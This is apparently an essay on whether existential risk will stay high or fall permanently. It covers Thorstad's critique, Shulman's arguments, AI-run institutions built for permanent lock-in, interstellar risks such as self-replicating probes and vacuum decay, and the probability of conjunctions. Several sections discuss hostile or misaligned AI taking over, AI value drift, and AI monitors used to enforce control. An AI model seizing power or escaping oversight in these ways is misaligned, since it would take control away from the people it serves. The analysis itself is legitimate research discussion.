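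Many modest improvements could add up to a large one. Eight independent changes that each halved the risk would cut it by a factor of 256. Thorstad accepts that a combination of virtues might be enough, but points out that nobody has argued for this in detail. The changes probably wouldn't be independent, since patience and prudence would help against many of the same dangers.

A critic in the discussion of Thorstad's paper notes that engineers often achieve much larger reductions in risk, as they have with aircraft. But they did it partly by studying crashes, and nobody would be left to study human extinction, although people can learn from near misses and smaller disasters.

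Humanity would also have to stay wise. Suppose it reduces existential risk to 0.1 percent per century, but each century has a 1 percent chance of losing its wisdom for good and returning to a 20 percent risk. Its expected future is then about 95 centuries instead of 999. Any form of safety that each generation has to learn again could be lost in this way, which is one reason to look for safety in technology instead.

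### Shulman's reasons for expecting safety

*Time of perils*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, cites the researcher Carl Shulman's view that the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Shulman gives seven reasons:

1. Wealth and technology will protect people from every natural disaster.
2. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation will protect them from biological threats.
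3. Countries that stay out of a nuclear war will be able to survive the nuclear winter that follows.
4. Cheap local production will need only short supply chains, which people can rebuild after a disruption.
5. Settlements in space will survive disasters elsewhere.
6. AI that shares human goals will block AI that doesn't, along with many other threats.
7. Advanced technology will make policies stable. For example, the same AI police could enforce a treaty against wars of mass destruction for billions of years.

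Shulman's first four reasons would hold even if humanity couldn't prevent disasters. A neutral country that could grow food without sunlight would survive a nuclear winter even if nuclear wars were as likely as before. These protections seem achievable, and they would greatly reduce the chance that a known danger kills everyone. They would help less against new risks, because a barrier against germs may be useless against a weapon nobody has thought of. Space settlement raises separate problems of distance and timing. The general case for lasting safety therefore depends heavily on AI and stable policies.

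Shulman argues that a hostile AI system would have a much better chance today than later. Most of the energy and raw materials in the solar system are unused, so a hostile system could multiply very quickly. Once friendly systems were using those resources, a hostile one would be vastly outnumbered and have little room to grow.

A critic doubts that the defenders would win reliably enough, and thinks attacks by hostile AI could still carry a 1 to 5 percent risk of extinction per century. At those rates humanity would last another 19 to 99 centuries on average. Being outnumbered matters a great deal to an attacker that has to win a war, but much less to one that needs only a single successful attack. Nobody knows which kind of attack future technology will favour.

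The argument for stable policies also implies that the world will "bounce around" until it settles into some stable situation, which could be extinction as well as permanent safety. If there is a fixed chance of reaching permanent safety each century, humanity will eventually reach it unless a catastrophe comes first. If each century has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a 10 percent chance of permanent safety, the two are equally likely to come first. If the chance of safety is only 1 percent per century, humanity has about a 9 percent chance of reaching it before a catastrophe.

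Shulman thinks humanity is more likely than not to reach a safe state, and guesses that the risk in that state would be about one in a million per century, leaving aside exotic possibilities such as someone switching off a simulation we live in. A risk that low would give humanity a 99 percent chance of lasting another million years, but practically no chance of lasting a billion. If two dangerous centuries came before the safe state, Thorstad's formula would value a 10 percent cut in today's risk at about 16,000 centuries.

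### Whether risk would flare up again

Thorstad accepts that even a small probability of a permanent drop in risk can make reducing today's risk extremely valuable. But risk could fall ten-thousandfold within 200 years, stay low for a while, and then occasionally spike to today's level or higher. People will probably invent more dangerous technologies, and more reckless leaders will control them.

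Rare flare-ups in risk can remove most of the value of safety. Suppose the risk per century falls to 0.1 percent after two centuries, but a random one in twenty later centuries has a 20 percent risk. The average risk in those later centuries is then about 1.1 percent, and a 10 percent cut in today's risk is worth about 1.5 centuries instead of 16. Removing all risk from the other later centuries would raise this only to 1.6.

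Thorstad also thinks it would be unusual for risk to rise and then fall permanently to almost nothing, so people shouldn't expect this without a specific argument. One critic replies that the alternatives are strange too. Humanity's long survival shows that the risk used to be low, so anyone who thinks it is high now already believes in one sudden change. The critic also points out that many dangers to individuals are temporary. Someone who recovers from an infection or a gunshot wound usually returns to about the same risk of death as before.

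The comparison supports a fall in risk, but only to about its original level. The critic concedes that people who survive such dangers rarely end up much safer than they were before. For humanity, the original level is roughly the risk from natural causes, which is low enough for a very long future but not for one of a billion years.

Another participant suggests that the risk might rise and fall in long cycles, in which case today's danger would be only the first peak. The first critic agrees that leaving this out was a mistake. It is hard to say which pattern is most likely without knowing what drives the risk. Another commenter points out that a recovering patient is a poor model for a civilisation that keeps inventing things. However, the supply of dangerous inventions may run out.

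Thorstad says that without superintelligent AI, it is harder to defend the claim that existential risk would fall permanently. He argues that new weapons and leaders would keep appearing, and that ordinary institutions have never lasted for the millions of years that guarding against these threats would require.

### Institutions that AI could keep stable

In 2021 even proponents regarded the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years as underdeveloped. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, called it one of the weakest parts of a series of essays on why this century might be the most important. He described the main discussion as "pretty hand-wavy" and could point only to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

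Riedel later wrote a much fuller account with Lukas Finnveden and Shulman, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that with such AI it would be feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, though they don't argue that anyone will build one.

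The institution first needs to preserve its goal. A written constitution doesn't show how its founders would have judged a situation they never imagined. The institution could therefore store AI systems that understood the founders' aims in detail, or perhaps digital copies of the founders' brains. Whenever a difficult case arose, it could start a fresh copy and ask for a judgement.

Copying would also protect those minds from damage. Suppose a given piece of data in any one copy has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted before the next check. If the institution keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the chance of error falls to about 0.03 percent. With eleven copies, it is about one in two billion. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would store them far apart. Destroying all of them would then take a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack. Natural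 disasters would threaten AI systems less than they threaten humans, because AI systems don't need crops and could run on nuclear power while dust blocked the sun.

The institution also needs loyal staff. Human regimes depend on soldiers and officials who can rebel, and on leaders who die. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Sandberg suggesting that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, so immortality alone wouldn't make a regime last. Replacing every essential supporter with an AI system that shared the institution's goal would make a bigger difference.

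This requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to give AI systems the goals people intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a stable institution would need to solve only an easier version, because human-level systems would be enough. It could also use slow and expensive methods to check those systems, because it could ban its competitors.

The systems might still change as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset them to an earlier state, test them in simulated crises, and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For important decisions, it could present the evidence to many fresh copies in different orders and see whether they agreed. If some line of thought kept changing the systems' values, the institution could forbid it. At the extreme, it could stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

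Finally, the institution must have no rival that could overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it begins with uncontested military and economic power. It could produce far more loyal AI systems than there are people, and use some of them to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or forming a rival power. In the most extreme version, each person would have a separate AI system watching them all the time. Finnveden and colleagues estimated in 2022 that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 per person per year. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall below $900 a year.

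Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storage and rivals are solid. They are less sure about loyalty, because nobody can rule out every way an AI system's values might drift. They still think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it met a powerful alien civilisation.

The assumption of uncontested power is harder to accept than the engineering. Many countries would have to give up their independence, or one would have to dominate the others. AI might make agreement easier. States often can't trust each other to keep a treaty once circumstances change, but rivals could design an AI system together, inspect it, and give it enough power to enforce their compromise. They would still have to trust the inspection and reach a deal before one of them became strong enough to win without a treaty.

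*Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a similar argument about superintelligence. If a benign superintelligent AI gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors, it might suppress the other existential risks permanently. According to the post, the odds may be against this, but it isn't wildly unlikely.

*High risk, low reward* sets the AI argument aside in a footnote because it raises questions too large for a single paper. Thorstad returned to it in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a podcast interview with Jacob Haimes recorded in October 2025. He thinks the most popular argument for the time of perils now depends on the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than any human. Thorstad has written a paper against that hypothesis, and he says anyone who expects AI to remove all other risks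 without a singularity needs to explain where such powers would come from.

That is a fair challenge to people who expect a superintelligence to solve every problem. It is less effective against *AGI and Lock-in*, which requires only human-level AI and relies on copying, supervision and overwhelming numbers. But the paper's main claim is that an institution could last, which doesn't quite mean that it could foresee every new danger. If an institution run by human-level AI allowed new technology, it might still approve something disastrous.

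### When the protector fails or is itself the danger

Keeping many copies protects against random errors, but not against a mistake that all the copies share. If every copy has the same wrong theory of physics, they may all approve the same fatal experiment. Even a 0.1 percent chance per century that the whole system fatally misjudges a new danger in this way would be far too high for a billion-year future, however perfectly the institution preserves its goals.

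Using several different kinds of AI would make shared mistakes less likely but disagreement and drift more likely. Finnveden and colleagues mention that concentrating power in one system might allow a single hack to cause worldwide damage that a more decentralised world would avoid.

An institution could avoid new risks by stopping technological progress. The halt would have to come late enough that people could leave Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable, and a permanent halt much earlier than that could itself count as an existential catastrophe.

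Building the protector is also dangerous. Finnveden and colleagues think that if people keep building more capable AI without ever solving the alignment problem, AI systems with the wrong goals will probably rule the world. The methods that would make a good institution last could also protect a bad one. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger exists whether or not AI escapes human control. Superintelligent AI would give its users great power and make dangerous technologies easier to create, so even obedient AI could raise the risk before any institution was ready to contain it.

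On Thorstad's assumptions, though, even a very dangerous transition can seem worthwhile. If risk stays at 20 percent per century, the future is worth four centuries. If a transition carries a 50 percent chance of catastrophe but lowers the risk afterwards to 0.1 percent per century, the future is worth about 500. Even with a 90 percent chance of catastrophe, it is worth about 100. People who are convinced that other risks will stay high may therefore accept a very dangerous transition to escape them, so it matters a great deal whether they are right.

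The comparison also leaves out the option of waiting. At a risk of 20 percent per century, a ten-year delay carries a risk of about 2.2 percent. If the transition has a 50 percent chance of success now, the delay is worthwhile if it raises that chance to just over 51 percent. A high background risk is therefore a weak argument for rushing if people use the time to make the transition safer.

### The price of permanence

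An institution that prevented every catastrophe could still make the future worse. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical world where small terrorist groups could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 percent less valuable at all later times. If a future with neither extinction nor the government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Someone who always minimised existential risk would choose the government, even though it is the worse option.

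The example depends on the danger lasting only one century. Suppose instead that the risk without the government is 1 percent in every century, and that the government would reduce it to 0.1 percent. In the Simple Model, the future is then worth 99 centuries without the government and about 949 with it, after the 5 percent loss. Even if the government destroyed 90 percent of the value of every future century, the future would still be worth slightly more with it than without it. But a permanent loss that large would usually count as an existential catastrophe, so the persistent-risk claim can be used to justify the kind of outcome that people who study existential risk want to prevent.

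Forethought thinks some values or institutions are reasonably likely to become effectively permanent this century, and that this is at least as likely as extinction. It could happen gradually, without anyone planning a permanent state from the beginning. A dictator might secure power for ten years, use that time to find ways of holding on for another twenty, and by then have AI that could make the regime permanent.

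Permanence can be partial. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They point out that some permanence may be necessary to stop someone else from imposing bad values later. But the more freedom an institution leaves, the more ways danger can return. For example, one bad election could bring back the risk if voters can abolish the protections, though without that power they would have no remedy if the protections turned out to be oppressive.

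The same difficulty arises in deciding how much the institution may forbid. An AI system that only enforced a ban on listed weapons would leave most of life alone, but it would miss new kinds of weapons. To stop new risks, it would need authority to decide for itself which activities were too dangerous, including ones its founders never considered. That authority could cover almost any major social or scientific change, and the people under it might have no way to overrule a mistake.

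## Whether spreading to other stars would bring safety

Settling other stars seems to offer safety without an all-powerful institution. If humanity lived in many places, a disaster in one would leave the others intact, and the survivors could later resettle the place that was lost. Sagan thought that every civilisation that lasts must become spacefaring for this reason. Ćirković's *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* makes a similar case against Torres, who expects space settlement to lead to endless war. He argues that one biosphere is always more fragile than several, and that without extensive space technology, natural disasters would end humanity long before Earth became uninhabitable.

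Having several settlements greatly reduces the risk of extinction if they fail independently. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of dying out in any century, and survivors always rebuild the lost ones. Humanity's risk of extinction per century is then 1 percent with two settlements and one in a million with six. If humanity added, on average, slightly more than one settlement each time its age increased tenfold, it would have some chance of lasting forever.

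More settlements don't help against disasters that strike everywhere at once. If all the settlements also share a 0.1 percent risk of destruction per century, going from six settlements to six thousand leaves the total risk at about 0.1 percent. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that the risks from disease, war and tyranny are partly correlated across planets, and that the risks from hostile AI and vacuum collapse are almost completely correlated.

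Thorstad doubts that space settlement would end the time of perils, partly because it protects mainly against natural disasters, which Ord estimates contribute very little to today's risk. Settlement may also come too late. In one Metaculus forecast, the median date for the first interstellar mission was 2248, with a one in four chance that it would come after 2500. At a risk of 20 percent per century, humanity has about a 61 percent chance of surviving until 2248. If self-sufficient settlements took another 800 years, the chance of surviving until then would be about 10 percent.

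One critic of Thorstad answers that only a few settlements need to survive. Some groups would leave to escape Earth's civilisation or to preserve humanity, and might refuse all contact. A hostile AI system or a dangerous ideology can travel as a radio signal, but it can only reach settlements that receive the signal. Distance would also make war harder and leave settlements with less to fight about.

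But refusing contact doesn't stop an attacker that can travel to the colony. Another participant in that discussion points out that an AI able to wipe out humanity on Earth could probably send machines after a colony on Pluto, which current spacecraft can reach in about ten years. Early colonies would also be fragile and might depend on Earth for supplies. The critic's answer works best for self-sufficient settlements around other stars, which would take the longest to build.

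### More settlements, more chances to start a disaster

A galactic risk is one that could destroy a civilisation spread over many star systems. Jordan Stone (2026), in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, develops an argument from the year before that settling the galaxy would make such a disaster more likely, because any one of the settlements could start it. If each of N settlements has a chance p of doing so in any century, the chance that it happens within T centuries is

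1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

If each of 100,000 settlements has a one in a billion chance per century of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so within a million years is about 63 percent. For a single settlement, the chance over the same period is one in 100,000.

Stone quotes Ord's remark that 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. For the total to stay at 1 percent per century, each system's risk would have to be one in ten trillion.

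A simple model combines this effect with the benefit of backups. Each settlement has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying all the others too.

| Settlements | Risk per century that humanity loses all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |

Six is the safest number of settlements only because of the invented inputs. But whenever settlements can destroy each other and there is no defence, adding more eventually increases the overall risk.

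The problem gets worse while a civilisation is still expanding. If it spreads in all directions at a constant speed, the number of settlements grows roughly as t³, where t is time. For the summed risk to stay finite, the risk per settlement would have to fall faster than 1/t⁴, compared with 1/t for a civilisation of fixed size.

The formula assumes that p is known and that settlements act independently. If there is a 90 percent chance that physics rules out all such disasters, the total risk can't exceed 10 percent, however many settlements there are. Settlements with the same laws and AI systems might also be nearly all safe or nearly all dangerous. A well-governed star system can restrain its most reckless citizen, so N isn't simply the number of people or planets, and doubling a system's population needn't double the risk. Accidents are harder to rule out, because even careful settlements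 that share the same goals could each make a fatal mistake.

So the argument depends heavily on whether a single settlement could really start something that would spread between stars and overcome every defence.

### Self-replicating machines

A self-replicating probe would fly to a star, build copies of itself from the material there and send them on. If each probe made two copies, the 37th generation would outnumber the stars in a galaxy of 100 billion. Nothing in known physics forbids such machines, since living things already copy themselves. Someone could release destructive probes on purpose, or copying errors could turn mining probes into dangerous ones.

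It is less clear that hostile probes could defeat a civilisation as advanced as the one that built them. Writing in 2025, Stone expected attackers to win at the limits of technology, because a probe could study any defence and redesign itself to overcome it. Critics replied that an advanced civilisation could watch for hostile probes and destroy them before they became too numerous.

Distance also makes it hard to aim. An attacker ten light-years away sees a target as it was ten years ago, and a laser beam takes another ten years to arrive. If a space habitat changes its speed by one metre per second at the start of those twenty years, it will end up about 630,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected, which is more than the distance from Earth to the Moon. Planets can't change course like this, so the defence works best for people who live in movable habitats.

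Ćirković also thinks defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in supplies, information and the ability to concentrate their forces. Few attackers would have a reason to cross interstellar space for plunder while billions of stars were undefended. A weapon that could destroy the Milky Way by pulling apart all its stars would need as much energy as would be released by converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy, and the process would last tens of millions of years.

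That calculation doesn't rule out self-replicating machines, which could collect energy from each star they reached and kill the people living around it without moving the star. Ćirković's points about defence are more relevant, and Stone has since moved towards the same view, writing in 2026 that physics probably favours defenders and that self-replicating spacecraft might be easy to stop unless they first grew powerful in uninhabited space. That could happen if a civilisation left large regions unwatched.

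### Strange matter

Protons and neutrons are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain strange quarks, and physicists have suggested that it could be more stable than ordinary matter. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) discusses the fear that particle accelerators might produce small, negatively charged lumps of it, called strangelets. Such a strangelet would attract atomic nuclei and might convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed a planet.

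Nobody knows whether stable strange matter is possible. Colliding neutron stars might produce it, and an advanced civilisation might be able to make it by compressing ordinary matter enough.

Strange matter would be a galactic risk only if the planet it converted threw out strangelets that reached other stars. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that a chain reaction of this kind that spread more slowly than light would appear to astronomers as growing dark spheres. Other settlements could also see it coming and might shield themselves or move away. Strange matter seems a weaker candidate than self-replicating machines because nobody knows whether it exists and it can't adapt to a defence.

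### Vacuum decay

Vacuum decay is the hardest case, because there may be no defence against it. In physics, the vacuum is the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill space. The present vacuum may be only metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow halfway down a hill. If so, it could last an immensely long time but could in principle drop to a lower state. The vacuum has changed before, within the first second after the Big Bang, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Vacuum Stability*.

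*Destroying the universe*, a post from 2026, compares vacuum decay to bubbles forming in a fizzy drink. The energy a bubble releases grows with its volume, but forming its surface takes energy, so very small bubbles vanish and larger ones grow. A large enough bubble of the lower-energy vacuum would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody would get a useful warning, because light from the bubble would arrive only just before the bubble did.

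The Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics, suggests that such a lower state exists for the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. But this conclusion assumes the theory holds at energies roughly a million times higher than the Large Hadron Collider can reach, and even if it does, current measurements don't completely rule out a stable vacuum. If the vacuum is metastable, calculations suggest it would take far longer than the age of the universe to decay by itself.

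Triggering vacuum decay would take little energy. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, estimates that a bubble just large enough to grow contains about 500 joules, which a 60-watt light bulb uses in eight seconds. But the energy has to take the form of about 1,000 Higgs bosons overlapping in one tiny region. Collisions between a few particles almost never produce this arrangement, however energetic they are. A hot fireball doesn't help either, because heat makes the present vacuum more stable.

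Strumia sketches two ways around this and describes them as unrealistic speculation. In one, many colliders would fire Higgs bosons at a single point from less than a thousandth of a millimetre away, so that the bosons arrived before they decayed. According to *Destroying the universe*, each beam would need an accelerator about 25 times as long as the distance from Earth to the Moon if it were built with existing methods.

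In the other method, streams of electrons would meet at a point and make Higgs bosons build up there, much as light builds up in a laser. In Strumia's simplified simulation, a strong enough stream triggers the decay, but one 10 percent weaker doesn't. The total energy is about the same as in five litres of petrol, but each electron would need millions of times the energy of a proton in the Large Hadron Collider. Strumia used favourable assumptions and says a full calculation is needed to tell whether the method could work.

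Strumia also considers whether someone could contain a bubble by surrounding it with extremely hot particles, and extract energy from it. If that ever looked feasible, a civilisation might create a bubble without wanting to destroy anything.

*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay at about 25 percent. This estimate combines a 10 percent chance through the Higgs field with a 16 percent chance through some instability in quantum gravity, which nobody yet understands.

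Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, surveyed 105 physicists and received 20 replies. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6 percent probability that the vacuum is metastable. They were then asked how likely it was that, if the vacuum is metastable, arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. Eleven respondents answered zero, five gave at least 90 percent, one gave 50 and one gave 10. The paper reports an average of 18.8 percent, but with these answers the average across 20 respondents would be at least about 25 percent.

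The average isn't very informative, because hardly anyone holds a view close to it. Those who answered zero mostly argued that natural events would already have triggered the decay if it were possible, or that the energies are out of reach. Those who gave high answers reasoned that a sufficiently advanced civilisation can do anything the laws of physics allow. Stone and colleagues suspect that fear of alarming the public about colliders may have lowered some answers.

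The high answers seem too confident, because physics can describe a state that nobody could ever bring about. One commenter gives the example of a black hole with a mass of 10^100 kilograms, when the observable universe contains only about 10^53. The Higgs bubble is a less obvious case because it needs so little energy, but there may still be no way to arrange a thousand short-lived particles precisely enough.

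### What the natural record leaves open

Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with atoms for billions of years. The most energetic one ever detected could produce a collision about 50 times more energetic than those in the Large Hadron Collider. If collisions like that could destroy a planet or the vacuum, they would already have done it many times.

Only survivors can examine this record, so Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that doesn't depend on Earth's survival. No planet in the solar system has become a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and many stars more than ten billion years old are still shining.

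Vacuum decay needs a different argument, since nobody could see it happen elsewhere and survive. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, relatively late for a habitable planet. If vacuum decay often destroyed whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier, before their region was destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom used Earth's late formation to calculate, with 99.9 percent confidence, that such natural catastrophes strike a given place less than once in a billion years on average.

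*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that the calculation contains a fundamental error. If catastrophes destroy planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving for a given time doesn't depend on when it formed. The bound follows only if the same catastrophes would also have stopped the planet from forming. A stray black hole that passed through long before the solar system existed wouldn't have stopped Earth from forming. The objection is right about black holes and strangelets, but vacuum decay meets the condition, because planets could never form in a region it had destroyed.

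Even if the bound is correct, it isn't very reassuring over a billion years. A rate of exactly one catastrophe per billion years would leave humanity a 37 percent chance of lasting that long.

The bound also provides little evidence about deliberate triggers. Tegmark and Bostrom extend it to particle accelerators only because nature produces equivalent collisions at least a thousand times more often, and they say it doesn't generally apply to disasters that require technology. Strumia finds that collisions between two cosmic rays may have reached the energies at which the Higgs field becomes unstable, but that a thousand cosmic rays have never collided at once at such energies. A determined civilisation might try to produce such a collision. The early universe wasn't an equivalent test, because its heat would have stabilised the vacuum.

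### How likely it is that any of these dangers is real

In 2025 Stone guessed the probability that each of ten dangers is physically possible, and the probability that it would end a galactic civilisation if someone started it. A commenter replied to most of the main ones individually.

| Danger | Possible | Would end a galactic civilisation | Commenter's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | An advanced civilisation could probably find and destroy them in time |
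| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | No opinion |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | Being possible in principle doesn't mean that anyone could trigger it |
| Hostile superintelligent AI | 100% | 80% | Technology probably favours defence |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | Technology probably favours defence |

The other five entries, which include time travel and collisions with other universes, each got a 10 percent chance of being possible. Stone concluded that at least one item on the list was extremely likely to be a real threat, and the guesses do imply a probability above 99 percent if they are independent.

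But most of that comes from the three entries where the commenter expects defence to win. If those are removed and the chance that someone could trigger vacuum decay is set at 9 percent (roughly the product of the survey's two reported averages), the total falls to about 52 percent. Much of the remainder comes from giving 10 or 20 percent to physics that may not exist. Stone said a conservative figure for such entries would be nearer 1 percent. If strange matter, time travel and the three other strange-physics entries each get 1 percent, and social collapse is removed because it wouldn't automatically spread everywhere, the total is about 13 percent.

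In 2026 Stone's estimate of the chance that at least one galactic risk is real varied from day to day, between 20 and 70 percent. The list of these risks is probably incomplete, which is a reason for a higher estimate. Even a 20 percent chance would be very serious, but it would leave an 80 percent chance that more settlements bring no such danger.

### Monitors and escape

Several commenters doubted that settlers would be free to start such a disaster. AI monitors could travel with them and stop any dangerous project, and superintelligent AI will probably exist long before humanity has settled many stars. Stone worried that the first ships might leave too early, but accepted that later, faster ships could probably catch up with them.

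This would be a lasting institution kept stable by AI, but distance would make that stability harder to enforce. Ćirković notes that messages take minutes or hours within the solar system, and that the delays of years or decades between nearby stars are comparable to those in ancient empires. Delays reach thousands of years only across the whole galaxy, and a monitor that far away would have to act alone.

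Monitoring should be easiest for technologies that need the largest equipment. A particle accelerator many times longer than the distance to the Moon would be hard to hide, at least from a monitor in the same star system. A small laboratory making self-replicating machines could be much harder to find. The worst case would be a way to trigger vacuum decay with small equipment, though nobody has yet described one.

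Other commenters hoped that settlements could outrun the danger. If two ships leave in opposite directions at 70 percent of the speed of light, their speeds combine to about 94 percent of the speed of light, not 140 percent, so a signal or a bubble from one could still reach the other. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant galaxies out of each other's reach, but our group of galaxies won't be cut off from the rest for another 100 to 150 billion years.

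*Destroying the universe* models this race by assuming that humanity spreads from galaxy to galaxy at the speed of light and that each newly settled galaxy may immediately start vacuum decay. The galaxies at the frontier survive because a bubble of decay behind them never catches up. If settlement starts about 1,000 bubbles within the region humanity can ever reach, roughly 1.2 percent of the galaxies survive.

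If a galaxy takes a million years after settlement to start a bubble, the frontier has to move at more than 99.99 percent of the speed of light to stay ahead. At lower speeds, the surviving share falls exponentially as the number of bubbles grows. Escape could therefore save some of a very large civilisation, but only if it expands at almost the speed of light.

### Plans for a vulnerable universe

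The blogger Bentham's Bulldog later named Stone's idea the Vulnerable Universe hypothesis, and Stone returned to it in February 2026 to look for solutions. Stone reasons that galactic disasters become inevitable only if space contains actors who are powerful, numerous, and free to make their own decisions. Removing any one of these conditions would greatly reduce the danger.

A civilisation could limit power by capping the resources any group may own below the amount needed to start a disaster, and by letting a stronger enforcer punish violations. Stone worries the enforcer could become corrupt or cause a disaster itself. The cap also assumes that galactic disasters need enormous resources. Stone suggests vacuum decay might take at least the energy of a star, but Strumia estimates the energy of the bubble itself at 500 joules. If Strumia is right, a ban on certain accelerators would be more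 useful than a limit on energy.

Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* proposes a ban of this kind, an interstellar "Planck Collider Treaty" modelled on the 1963 treaty that limited nuclear tests. It would be difficult to enforce, because a member 1,000 light-years away would not learn of a forbidden collider until 1,000 years after it was built. A bubble from the collider might arrive soon after the news.

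Stone suggests sending the same AI systems to every star so that settlements make the same decisions, and thinks that advanced civilisations might reach the same moral conclusions by themselves. They would only need to agree not to risk everyone's destruction. But every one of them would have to agree, because a single exception could destroy them all. Identical AI systems could also all make the same mistake.

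The last option is to have fewer independent actors. Machines could collect energy from other stars without anyone living there, or people could live in virtual worlds with no way to affect anything outside them. Either plan might preserve much of the value of a large future, but it would remove the independent backups that made space settlement look safe.

Stone doesn't choose between these plans, expects any plan made now to be very bad, and thinks work on AI alignment is more useful for the time being. All the plans also assume that humanity is alone. If other civilisations exist and can start a galactic disaster, staying on Earth wouldn't prevent it. Tegmark and Bostrom's bound would cover alien disasters only if they had been happening at a steady rate since the early universe, but civilisations able to cause them may have appeared much later.

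## Why both predictions are conjunctions

The persistent-risk claim and the time of perils hypothesis are both conjunctions, meaning that each requires several things to be true at once. A conjunction can't be more probable than its least probable part, because that part is true whenever the whole conjunction is. If humanity has a 20 percent chance of ever reaching a lasting safe state, any prediction that includes reaching one has at most a 20 percent chance of coming true.

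The probability of the whole comes from multiplying the parts, but each has to be a conditional probability, meaning the chance that it holds if the earlier parts do. For three parts,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose a garden party has a 60 percent chance of sun and a 40 percent chance of rain. The chance that most guests come is 80 percent if it is sunny and 5 percent if it rains, which makes 50 percent overall. The chance that it is sunny and most guests come is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent. Multiplying 60 percent by the overall 50 percent gives 30 percent, which is too low because it ignores that guests are more likely to come when it is sunny.

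### The persistent-risk claim in five parts

The persistent-risk claim needs all of the following:

1. Dangerous technologies remain to be found.
2. Some of them can end the civilisation of their time, which may be much larger and tougher than today's.
3. Defences fail to keep up with them.
4. No lasting safe state comes first.
5. The risks don't shrink fast enough for their sum to stay small.

Someone who gives each of the five parts an 80 percent probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. The claim can therefore be probably false even if each part is likely. Being 90 percent sure of the claim requires an average of about 98 percent for each part.

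Some parts are more doubtful than others. If defences keep failing and no safe state ever arrives, the final part, that the risks won't shrink quickly, is probably true, although each new danger could still be much smaller than the last. Raising the probability of that part to 95 percent brings the combined probability to 39 percent.

It is harder to assume that humanity will never reach a lasting safe state. The essay *The discount rate is not zero* estimates that humanity will last about 8,200 more years on average, assuming that risk settles at a constant rate and never falls further. Shulman commented that this requires far more than 99 percent confidence that humanity won't reach a stable safe state. The arithmetic supports that objection, since a civilisation with a risk of one in a million per century lasts 100 million years on average. Even a 1 in 12,000 chance of reaching such a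 low risk would therefore double the essay's estimate.

But an average lifetime can be long even when early catastrophe is very likely. If the chance of reaching safety is 1 percent and the essay is otherwise right, humanity would last about a million years on average but still have a 99 percent chance of catastrophe within 100,000 years. Shulman's objection therefore undermines the essay's estimate of humanity's lifespan much more than it does the persistent-risk claim, which requires only that safety be unlikely.

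The five parts also describe only one way for humanity to fail. Natural disasters or existing weapons could eventually cause a catastrophe even if nobody invented anything dangerous again. Someone who gives the persistent-risk claim a 33 percent probability could therefore still think humanity has almost no chance of lasting a billion years.

### The time of perils hypothesis in four parts

In December 2025 Thorstad divided the opposing prediction in a similar way. According to Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, the versions of the time of perils hypothesis behind very high estimates of the future's value often make four claims:

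1. Existential risk is startlingly high now, for example 10 to 20 percent this century.
2. It will fall quickly within a few centuries.
3. It will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude, meaning 10,000-fold to 100,000-fold.
4. It will then stay low, without exception, for something like a million or a billion years.

Thorstad allows that weaker versions may be more plausible, but doubts that this combination deserves even a 1 percent probability. People who use it to argue that the future is enormously valuable usually add claims about how large and happy the future population will be, which makes their full prediction even less probable.

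Having four premises does not by itself make a prediction extremely improbable. Their joint probability is about 1 percent if each has a probability of about 32 percent, and about one in 100,000 if each has about 6 percent. Thorstad also mentions 10^(−15), which would require the premises to average about 1 in 5,600. A figure that low requires a strong argument against at least one of them. Most of the disagreement is about how improbable such claims are before anyone argues for them.

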